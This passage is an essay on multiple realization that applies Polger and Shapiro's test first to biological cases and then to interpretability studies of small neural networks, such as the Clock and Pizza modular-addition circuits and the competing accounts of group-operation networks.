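Their other argument is that the rewired auditory cortex had partly turned into visual cortex. It had developed columns of cells tuned to angles, although their pinwheel patterns were only a quarter as dense as usual. Polger and Shapiro say that the ferrets could see to the extent that this cortex resembled visual cortex, and saw badly to the extent that it did not. The remaining differences between the two kinds of cortex would then explain how the ferrets' sight differed from normal sight, but not what the two had in common. By Godman's account, the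 case therefore fails on both relevance and individual variation.

The argument from poorer eyesight is weak. Godman objects that psychologists routinely treat people as having the same capacity, such as working memory, even though some perform better than others. Fang points out that old or short-sighted ferrets would also do badly at detecting stripes, and nobody would say that they lack sight. The test itself assumes that members of one kind can vary, since otherwise it would not need a condition on individual variation.

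The argument from the cortex's structure is more convincing. Fang replies that the rewired cortex is a kind of its own, because the way its cells cluster lies between the patterns of normal visual and auditory cortex. Fang thinks any reason to group it with visual cortex would be an equally good reason to group it with auditory cortex. Even if that is right, it only helps show that the case meets the difference condition. The relevance condition requires that the features that set the rewired cortex apart help the ferrets see, and the evidence suggests that they mostly hinder the ferrets' vision.

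### Indirect evidence

The failure of a few well-known examples does not show that multiple realization is rare, since there may be better ones. In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor argued that some general facts make it likely. Polger and Shapiro examine Block and Fodor's three main arguments, which appeal to plasticity, convergent evolution and the conceivability of artificial minds. They conclude that in each case the evidence does not make multiple realizability more likely than identities between mental and brain states.

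Plasticity would be good evidence for multiple realization if any area of the brain could take over the work of any other while keeping its own structure. But the ferrets' auditory cortex became more like visual cortex as it took on the work of seeing.

The argument from convergent evolution is that distantly related animals have evolved similar mental abilities and are unlikely to have evolved the same mechanism each time. Polger and Shapiro reply that evolution produces variation of every sort, so there is no general reason to expect the particular pattern their test requires, although it sometimes occurs. They also stress that the laws of nature limit how anything can do a given job, so where few designs would work, separate lineages may well evolve the same one.

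Their best illustration is hearing in birds and mammals. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, grant for the sake of argument that the two groups have the same auditory capacities. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, which has layers. Birds have no neocortex, and the corresponding part of their brain consists of ball-like clusters of cells. The neuroscientist Harvey Karten concluded in 1969 that the two structures nevertheless have similar types of cells with similar connections. If cell types and connections matter and location doesn't, birds and mammals hear by the same kind of neural mechanism. The case then fails the difference condition, and Polger and Shapiro call it "samely the same". They add, provisionally, that later research suggests both structures descend from one in a common ancestor. If so, the example does not involve convergence.

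Philosophers have often appealed to fictional artificial minds, such as the android Commander Data in *Star Trek*. Polger and Shapiro dismiss these appeals in their book, remarking that "stories about Commander Data are not data", a point they discuss further in *Evidence and Modality*. Being able to imagine a machine that feels hungry doesn't show that anyone could build one, or that its hunger would be the same kind of state as ours.

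### What Polger and Shapiro conclude

Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realization exists, but conclude that it is rarer, and the evidence for it in psychology much weaker, than most philosophers have assumed. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, they say that some psychological kinds are identical to neural kinds while others have multiple realizers. A psychological kind may also be identical to a neural kind that has several molecular realizers. They call their position a modest identity theory because it requires only that the best overall account of mind and brain make substantial use of identities.

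The natural example they accept, the eye, is an organ and not a mental state. In *Evidence and Modality*, they say there isn't enough reason to believe that mental states in general are multiply realized, or even that they could be. They leave open whether good evidence exists for particular cases.

They also deny that psychology would lose its purpose if many mental states turned out to be brain states. Psychologists can show that changing a mental process changes what an animal does, even if that process is also a neural one.

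### Objections and replies

In the comments below Polger and Shapiro's summary of the book, Aizawa asked whether their conditions are necessary or sufficient. Polger and Shapiro introduce the conditions with the word "if", which suggests that meeting all four is sufficient. But they mostly use the conditions to reject cases, which works only if each condition is necessary. Otherwise a fast watch and a slow watch could fail the condition on individual variation and still be multiple realizers. Polger and Shapiro replied that meeting the conditions is both necessary and sufficient for evidence of multiple realization, as they currently understand it. They sometimes make a weaker claim because they may decide to add more conditions. This answer justifies their rejections, but it makes their acceptance of eyes as a case of multiple realization more tentative, since a new condition could reverse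 it.

Aizawa (2022), in *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, also attacks their account of realization itself, in which a thing or a kind realizes another kind by being a member of it. They can reply, as Fang notes they do in the book, that their approach to multiple realization doesn't depend on any particular account of realization.

Aizawa and Gillett's larger disagreement is about how common multiple realization is. On their view, the properties of a thing's parts realize a property of the whole, and multiple realization occurs when different properties of the parts, at the same scientific level, produce the same property of the whole. Aizawa gives an example from chemistry. A molecule has a dipole moment if its electric charge is unevenly spread. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms attract electrons with different strengths, but neither a molecule of two hydrogen atoms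 nor a molecule of two oxygen atoms has a dipole moment, because the two atoms in each molecule attract electrons equally. By this standard, Aizawa and Gillett think psychological properties are massively multiply realized.

Polger and Shapiro object that this makes multiple realization too easy to find, and that it would be odd if psychology's independence from neuroscience rested on tiny differences between potassium atoms. Aizawa gives two answers. First, a property with several realizers at the level of atoms may still have only one at the level of physiology, so differences between potassium atoms would not settle anything about neuroscience. Second, something can be common without being trivial, as sexual reproduction is. Aizawa also denies that every difference counts. For example, the two red opsins differ in how electric charge is distributed across them, but this does not affect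 normal colour vision, so it does not make them different realizers.

Aizawa also describes "compensatory differences", in which a change in one part makes up for a change in another. A current of 2 amps through a resistance of 3 ohms gives a voltage of 6 volts, and so does a current of 3 amps through 2 ohms. The two circuits have exactly the same voltage, so nobody can object that they are only roughly alike. In a discussion with Polger and Shapiro, Aizawa suggested a biological example, the reflex that moves our eyes to keep an image steady when we turn our heads. Our heads grow between infancy and adulthood, so the reflex has to adjust to keep working. Aizawa thought this was a fairer test of plasticity than the ferrets, since natural selection would have favored a reflex that keeps working as a child grows but would not have prepared ferrets for rewiring.

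Polger and Shapiro replied that this sort of variation isn't multiple realization, because nobody had thought it prevents the reduction of one science to another. They admitted that the dispute might be partly about words. It largely is, because Aizawa and Gillett want to describe how scientists explain wholes by their parts, whereas Polger and Shapiro want to know whether the identity theory survives. But Polger and Shapiro rely on the purpose of the test and don't show which of the four conditions the reflex fails. Someone with a different purpose, such as finding out whether a tool that works on one system will work on another, might have good reason to care about compensatory differences.

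Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that neuroscientists already have their own concept of multiple realization, which they call degeneracy. The term comes from biology, where it describes structurally different elements that perform the same function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neuroscientists adopted it partly because brain scans often show activity in different areas when different people do the same task, or when one person repeats it. Figdor accepts that some cases of degeneracy are not multiple realization, and concludes only that multiple realizability is a viable hypothesis about the brain. Based on their discussion of birds, Polger and Shapiro could respond that different areas may contain similar circuits, so activity in a different area does not show that a different kind of mechanism is at work.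 Researchers can therefore use brain scans to find possible cases of multiple realization, but to confirm them they need evidence about what the circuits in each area do.

Baysan, in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, complains that Polger and Shapiro neglect merely possible cases of multiple realization. Putnam's argument needs only a possible counterexample to the identity theory. Saying that the laws of nature limit how a mind can be built is not enough, because some philosophers are interested in what could happen under other laws. Baysan also suspects them of treating a lack of evidence for multiple realization as evidence against it.

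In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro answer that claims about what is possible need evidence too, since they know of no way to find out what is possible without evidence about what the world is like. If there are no actual examples, they say, it should be harder to show that multiple realization is possible, not easier. Baysan is right about the logic of identity, but the reply still has force. Imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O would not show that water could be something else. Similarly, someone who imagines a robot in pain has assumed that the robot's state is the same kind of state as ours.

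Baysan also accuses Polger and Shapiro of changing the terms of the debate by treating functionalism as a claim about every psychological kind and the identity theory as a claim about only some, so that a mixed result would favour the identity theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends them on this point because they have committed themselves to showing that identities are important to the best overall account of mind and brain, which is much harder than finding one or two identities.

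According to the same entry, Danny Booth worries that Polger and Shapiro defer too much to scientists about how to sort mental states into kinds. Many scientists regard that as a question for philosophers. Others define a mental state by what an animal does in a particular experiment, which is the sort of behavioural standard that Polger and Shapiro reject. They replied in 2018 that scientific classifications are the best evidence we have of which kinds exist. If scientists get the classifications wrong, they see that as a problem with the evidence and not with their account of multiple realization. That is a reasonable answer where there is a mature science. Where scientists disagree or have no settled classification, the test can't be applied until someone has argued for a way of sorting the cases.

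### Why the argument survives

In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro ask why most philosophers still find the argument from multiple realization obvious after fifty years of objections. They suspect it is because philosophers link the argument with the idea that thinking is a kind of computing. If minds are like programs, it seems to follow that they too could run on many different machines.

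Polger and Shapiro first question whether brains literally compute. Scientists use computational models to study the brain, but a model can be useful without literally describing what it represents. We can describe digestion as a function that turns undigested food into digested food, but that does not make the stomach a computer.

Polger and Shapiro argue that even if brains compute, it doesn't follow that mental states are multiply realizable. Philosophers often call computations abstract, which can mean two things. Numbers are abstract in the sense that they aren't physical, while a description is abstract if it leaves out details. "The stuff that fills the oceans" is an abstract description of water in the second sense, but water is still H2O and nothing else. If descriptions of the brain as a computer are abstract only in this second sense, they don't show that anything else could do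 what the brain does.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that computing is special because it is medium-independent, meaning that a computation depends only on how its physical signals differ along certain dimensions, such as how often neurons fire, and not on what the signals are made of. Polger and Shapiro reply that other causal processes also depend on some physical properties and not on others, so they think medium independence does not guarantee that things of different physical kinds could perform the same computation. They accept that a different theory of computation might guarantee this, in which case they would have been wrong about how common multiple realization is in the mind.

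Finally, they argue that computation could not support Fodor's wider claim about the special sciences, since geologists and historians do not explain things by computation. They also dispute Fodor's main example, Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Gold and silver coins lose metal when they wear down or people shave bits off them, and people spend the light coins and keep the heavy ones. Here the law holds because of the coins' physical features, which Fodor thought irrelevant. Still, Polger and Shapiro allow that the law covers various currencies, and people trust the dollar because the US government guarantees it, not because of what a dollar bill weighs. So the example still seems to have some of the generality Fodor saw in it.

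Polger and Shapiro think that psychology and the other special sciences can do without multiple realization anyway. Fodor held that a law of economics can hold whether or not the events it covers have anything physical in common. If so, they point out, the law does not depend on those events having nothing physical in common.

The doubt about whether brains literally compute does not arise for trained networks, because a network is a computation. But the point about abstract descriptions still applies. Saying that two networks both "find the exit" leaves out how each one does it, and only examining their circuits can show whether they do it in relevantly different ways.

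## Same task, different mechanism in small networks

Polger and Shapiro's four-part test is easiest to apply to networks small enough for researchers to work out what nearly every part does. The networks in this section add numbers, combine rearrangements or evaluate simple logic. None of them has a goal in the sense used here, but studying them can show whether networks ever do the same job in different ways, and how hard that is to establish.

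### Reordered units

Some differences between networks clearly don't count. Take a network with one hidden layer, which is a row of units between the input and the output. For an input $x$, its output is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b).$$

Here $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden units, $b$ holds a constant for each unit, $\sigma$ is a function that acts on each unit separately, and $W_2$ holds the weights out. Let $P$ be a matrix that puts the units in a new order, and $P^T$ the matrix that restores the old one. If we reorder the units along with their connections, $W_1$ becomes $PW_1$, $b$ becomes $Pb$ and $W_2$ becomes $W_2P^T$. Because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, we can reorder before or after applying it, with the same result:

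$$W_2P^T\sigma(PW_1x + Pb) = W_2P^TP\,\sigma(W_1x + b) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b) = f(x).$$

Ten units can stand in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ different orders, so a network with ten hidden units has that many equivalent versions.

These versions are not multiple realizers, because every unit has the same connections as before and only its place in a list has changed. No sensible classification of mechanisms would put the versions into different kinds, so they fail the difference condition. Even if someone did classify networks by the order of their units, that order plays no part in producing the output, so the versions would fail the relevance condition, like corkscrews that differ only in colour.

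Rescaling is a slightly harder case. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists several changes that leave a network's outputs exactly the same. One is to double the weights into a ReLU and halve the weights out of it. The second step makes up for the first, as in Aizawa's two electrical circuits, so Aizawa might count the original and rescaled networks as different realizers. Polger and Shapiro would presumably call this variation within one kind, since the unit still responds to the same inputs and has the same influence on the output.

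### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face, where nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do this with 59 "hours" instead of 12. They reported two mechanisms, the Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, and a new one they called the Pizza.

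Both mechanisms begin by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour face each hour takes up 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The Clock adds the angles. The total is 420°, or one full turn and another 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores the two coordinates of each point, though, and not its angle. To add angles $A$ and $B$ it has to multiply coordinates:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B,$$

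with a similar formula for the sine. Zhong and colleagues think that the network does this with attention, the component of a transformer that controls how much each part of the input contributes to later steps.

The Pizza finds the midpoint of the two points instead. The coordinates of 5 and 9 are $(-0.87, 0.5)$ and $(0, -1)$, so their midpoint is $(-0.43, -0.25)$, which is 0.5 from the centre in the direction 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which again is the position of 2.

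Doubling also solves a problem with pairs such as 1 and 11. Their angles, 30° and 330°, average 180°, but their midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 0°. Doubling either angle gives a whole number of turns, so the answer is 12 either way. The network can double an angle approximately without multiplying anything, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.

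The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint's distance from the centre is $|\cos\frac{A-B}{2}|$, which shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. It is zero for 3 and 9 (at 90° and 270°), for 1 and 7, and for 2 and 8. These pairs should give 12, 8 and 10, but they all have the same midpoint, so a network with only this circle can't tell them apart.

The trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies. At frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next goes $k$ times as far round the circle as at frequency 1. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but two numbers 29 apart are nearly opposite at frequency 1, where their midpoint is 0.03 from the centre. At frequency 17 it is 0.44 from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one of a Pizza network's circles, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With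 three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

The two mechanisms should also leave different traces in the outputs. Before it answers, a network gives every candidate answer a score. If $\theta_a$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c$ are the angles of the two inputs and a candidate, the scores from one circle are roughly

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

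The score for the right answer should therefore depend on the distance between the inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a measure called distance irrelevance, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 in their main Pizza network and 0.85 in their main Clock network. They also compared the effects of slightly changing the first input and the second. The similarity between these effects was 99% in the Pizza network, which just averages its inputs, and 33% in the Clock network.

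A network's design mostly determined which mechanism it learned. The researchers varied the strength of attention, down to constant attention, and found that strong attention led to Clocks and weak attention to Pizzas. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn a Clock. Some networks fell between the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clean circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

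### Whether the pair passes the test

If this description is right, the first two conditions are easy to meet, because both networks add correctly and calculate the answer instead of recalling it. One network multiplies coordinates, while the other averages them and doubles an angle.

The Clock and the Pizza also meet the relevance condition, because they differ in how they add. The Clock multiplies coordinates and the Pizza finds a midpoint, just as a mechanical watch keeps time with its escapement and a quartz watch with its crystal.

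The condition on individual variation is harder to judge. Networks that add can differ in which frequencies they use and in the confidence of their outputs for a given sum. Whether they multiply or average is a separate difference, since a Clock and a Pizza could use the same frequencies and still work differently. However, Polger and Shapiro rejected the two red opsins partly because a sensitive test showed small differences in how people matched colours. Distance irrelevance is a similarly sensitive test, so they could object that Clocks and Pizzas do slightly different things. But they accept that mechanical and quartz watches meet their conditions, even though the two usually differ in accuracy, so a small difference in performance can't be enough to disqualify a pair.

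Some networks fall between Clocks and Pizzas. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks have some circles that work as Clocks and others that work as Pizzas. If so, they combine two kinds of mechanism, as a hybrid car combines a petrol engine and an electric motor, and they don't show that Clocks and Pizzas are two ends of a continuous range.

So the pair would pass if the networks work as described. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they don't. They looked at the first layer of neurons after attention. If a Clock network had already added the angles by then, each group of neurons with the same frequency should place every pair of inputs on the edge of a circle, at the position of the answer. Instead, the pairs filled a disc, as midpoints do, even in a Clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues.

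They also explain why. Before the ReLU acts, a typical first-layer neuron computes approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R),$$

where training sets the shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a group, then everything the group encodes comes down to two numbers, $\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b$. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled. If the shifts are independent, the group encodes all four original coordinates, and the input pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle. In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal both with normal attention and with constant attention. There was a statistically significant difference between the two designs, but it was very small.

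The torus did appear in a third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not regard the disc and the torus as fundamentally different, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. Yet a network with a torus keeps information about each input that a network with a disc discards, and its neurons respond about equally to all pairs of inputs, including opposite ones. That difference affects how the network adds, so it plausibly meets the relevance condition.

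Some networks do produce Clock-like outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 for all of its networks trained to add with 31 numbers, whichever learning rule they used. This need not conflict with the finding about discs, which concerns the first layer and not the outputs. The paper also shows that a good fit can mislead. The Clock's formula accounted for 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza outputs, and the Pizza's formula fit artificial Clock outputs equally well. The best-known example of two mechanisms for one task is therefore in doubt, mostly because the evidence for it came from the outputs and the positions of the input numbers, and less from the steps in between.

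### Two accounts of the same networks

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn group operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that we can combine and undo. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks do this by multiplying matrices. On their account the network:

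1. turns each rearrangement into a matrix, using a scheme in which multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements;
2. multiplies the two matrices;
3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate answer, and scores the candidate by adding up the diagonal entries.

The score is highest when the candidate equals the combination, because the product is then the identity matrix. The Clock is a special case. For 5 + 9 on a 12-hour face, multiplying the matrices for 5 and 9 gives a rotation by 60°, and candidate $c$ scores $2\cos(60° - 30°c)$, which is highest when $c$ is 2.

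When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the activations that matched the main matrix product, the network did worse than random guessing. They found the same pattern in two architectures and seven groups. However, networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different sets of matrices. The researchers concluded that the networks share a family of mechanisms, but which members of it each network learns is fairly arbitrary.

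Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for five and six cards but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in one very simple case. The neurons instead responded to cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that have something in common, such as all 24 rearrangements of five cards that move card 1 to fifth place.

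A neuron can check whether the combined rearrangement sends card 1 to fifth place by adding two numbers. The first depends on where the first rearrangement sends card 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The second depends on which place the second rearrangement moves to fifth, and uses the same values with the signs reversed. When those two places match, the numbers add to zero, which means card 1 ends up fifth. There are 25 pairings of a card with a place, and the network can identify the answer by checking all of them.

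Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one number in each pair should stop the two from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. An ordinary ReLU misses a mismatch whenever the sum is negative, so replacing it with an absolute value should help. With that change, the network's error fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$.

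Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the neurons in every network they examined had both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed. They argue that neither account fully explains how the neurons work together. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe correctly, and the results went in the same direction as before, so passing those tests is weaker evidence for the coset account than it seems.

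Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the five-card problem and turned each explanation into such a proof. The proof based on cosets gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks. The proof based on their own, fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it would take to check every input. In most of the others, they found some way the network departed from the explanation.

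The networks described by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues came from the same training setup, and only the descriptions differed, though a reader could have mistaken them for two realizers of one task. Networks that fit Wu and colleagues' explanation and networks that don't are better candidates for multiple realization. Some of those that don't fit had larger weights and higher error, so they may be poorer versions of the same mechanism, which would be individual variation. Others may work differently, but nobody can apply the test to a mechanism until they have described it.

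### Marr's levels and the choice of grain

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to unify these accounts in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one large remainder problem with several small ones. For example, to find 5 + 9 on a 12-hour clock, we can divide 14 by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 2 each time. The numbers below 12 that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2.

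These lists are cosets. A prime number such as 59 has no factors to build them from, so the networks learn approximate cosets. A neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, which narrows down the answer. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it down differently, and the right answer is the one they all support. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and trained networks followed this pattern. When they trained networks on 66 hours, which does have factors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a related mechanism in a far larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which also uses several circles to add.

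McCracken and colleagues call the mechanisms that earlier researchers described "different realizations of one algorithmic template". They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a maze by visiting the nearest junctions first. Two programmers can both use breadth-first search but store the list of junctions in different ways. If McCracken and colleagues are right, several kinds of circuit carry out one algorithm, which is an example of multiple realization. In the later work on discs, many of the same researchers make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza circuits are themselves nearly the same.

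The neuroscientist David Marr offered a standard way to separate such claims by distinguishing three levels at which we can describe an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In a trained network, the particular weights and neurons naturally belong to the implementational level.

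| Level of description | Are Clock and Pizza networks the same? |
|---|---|
| Computation: which sum the network works out | Yes |
| Algorithm, described coarsely: narrow down the answer with several frequencies | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Algorithm, described finely: multiply coordinates, or average them and double the angle | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; nearly, in the first layer, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
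| Implementation: the particular weights and neurons | No, and neither are two Clock networks |

Marr's levels can resolve some disagreements about whether two networks are the same, because people are sometimes just talking about different levels. But the table needs two rows for the algorithm, because we can describe a procedure in more or less detail, and the levels don't determine how much detail to use. Polger and Shapiro faced the same difficulty with camera and compound eyes. The two networks are the same in both task and mechanism if we describe both coarsely, but they differ in both if we describe them finely enough, since their scores for the right answer vary in different ways. We find multiple realization only if we describe the task coarsely and the mechanism finely.

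That combination can be reasonable, but it needs to be justified. Someone predicting how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger clock needs only the shared template, while predicting whether the network will be less confident about nearly opposite inputs requires knowing whether it averages them. If Clocks exist, they and Pizzas would be different kinds for the second purpose.

### Equal outputs, different internals

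The examples so far came from ordinary training. Braun and colleagues asked how different two networks could be inside while still giving the same outputs. They mostly studied two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix of weights and then by another:

$$y = W_2W_1x.$$

For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden layer but not the output. Reordering the units is one example, but $Q$ can also stretch and mix them. In most cases the hidden layer can look like almost anything. For a task about placing items in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. They also took a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits and changed its activations for 1,024 images until these formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every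 training image the same label as before.

These differences are large, but they probably don't amount to multiple realization because they are irrelevant to how the network gets the answer. The second layer undoes whatever reshaping the first layer does, including the elephant. The case is also artificial, since the researchers built these networks deliberately and did not establish which solutions training would find.

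Braun and colleagues' other results help explain why trained networks often look more alike than they have to. A network with one hidden unit that should multiply its input by 6 could multiply by 2 and then by 3, or by 1 and then by 6. If both weights vary slightly at random, the average squared error is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the first network and 37 for the second. The minimum is 12, when both weights are $\sqrt6$. In larger linear networks too, they proved that the solutions least sensitive to noise in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between their hidden representations, and that this pattern reflects the task. Solutions that are robust to noise in the input or do well on new data need not share this pattern. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore push separate networks towards similar representations.

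Researchers often compare networks by how similar their hidden representations are, or by how well one network's activations predict the other's. In these experiments, the prediction scores depended more on each network's type of solution than on whether the two computed the same function. A score alone does not prove that two networks work in relevantly different ways or that they do the same job.

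*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to leave networks with a more harmful kind of disorder, called "fractured entangled representation." In such a representation, information that belongs together is split across separate parts of the network, and these parts are mixed up with others that should be independent. For example, two networks might draw the same face. In the first, a single number sets the size of both eyes. In the second, each eye has its own number, and one of those numbers also moves the mouth. Changing that number would resize one eye without the other and move the mouth as well.

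*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene. Such a difference in response is a good sign that the representations differ in a relevant way. The way the face-drawing networks organise information affects how they produce the face and what happens if we alter them. But any claim about how training tends to organise information remains a hypothesis, and a messier version of a mechanism is not always a different mechanism.

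### One network, many explanations

All these arguments rest on the assumption that a network has one mechanism to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

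The researchers tried the two usual strategies for explaining a network. In the first, they looked for circuits that could do the whole task alone, then worked out what each unit might be computing. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways.

In the second strategy, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that matched its intermediate steps. They counted a match only if replacing a step's value in the network with its value for a different input changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tested two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match them to the network.

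The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

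Some of this variety is less serious than it seems from the numbers. The XOR network has only six hidden units, so its 85 circuits must overlap heavily. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network with spare capacity might contain two working copies. Explanations that disagree about the details may also be equally good for predicting or controlling what a network does, which the researchers accept is enough for some purposes. But none of this explains away the two different algorithms that passed the same causal test.

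Finding different algorithms in two networks does not show that the networks work differently. Suppose one researcher finds the first XOR algorithm in network X, and another finds the second in network Y. The second algorithm might fit X just as well, and the first might fit Y. To show that the two realizers differ, the researchers would have to test both algorithms on both networks and find at least one algorithm that fits only one network. Better still, they could find an intervention for which the algorithms' predictions differ, and show that the networks respond differently to it.

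Zhong and colleagues did part of this by applying the same two measures to both of their networks. The differences they found are real, whether or not either network has a unique explanation. It is still uncertain whether those differences mean that one network multiplies and the other averages.

Claims that two networks work the same way need just as much care. If each network has thousands of valid explanations, two networks may well share some by chance, and a researcher who looks for a match will often find one. A match is more convincing if the researcher first chooses an explanation of one network and then tests it unchanged on the other.

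## How far learned features recur across models

Researchers disagree about whether two networks work in the same way even when the networks only add numbers. Nobody can yet analyze a whole language model in that much detail, so researchers who study large models usually ask only whether the features in one model also occur in others. If features recur widely, two models with the same goal are more likely to realize it in the same way.

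### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Its best-known statement is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image-recognition networks. The paper proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

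One of their main examples was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. To check that the neurons detect curves, they rotated images and saw one detector stop firing as the next started. They also built artificial detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.

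Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. The curve detectors they studied most closely are in an early layer, where there may be few good ways to process an image, so they are weak evidence about deeper layers.

Universality can mean at least four things:

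1. Same neurons: each neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs.
2. Same feature directions: both networks encode the same features, and a linear map translates the directions in one into the directions in the other.
3. Same geometry: both networks treat the same inputs as similar and the same inputs as different.
4. Same circuits: both networks combine their features in the same steps to produce their outputs.

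Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Two networks can encode the same features without matching neurons, because each can spread a feature across its neurons differently. They can also have the same geometry but different circuits. Given Polger and Shapiro's relevance condition, mismatched circuits would be much better evidence of multiple realization than mismatched neurons.

### How researchers measure similarity

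To look for matching neurons, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations. If neuron $i$ in the first network has activation $a_i(x)$ on input $x$, and neuron $j$ in the second has activation $b_j(x)$, their correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_x (a_i(x)-\bar a_i)(b_j(x)-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (a_i(x)-\bar a_i)^2\,\sum_x (b_j(x)-\bar b_j)^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. A neuron with an exact counterpart has a correlation of 1 with it.

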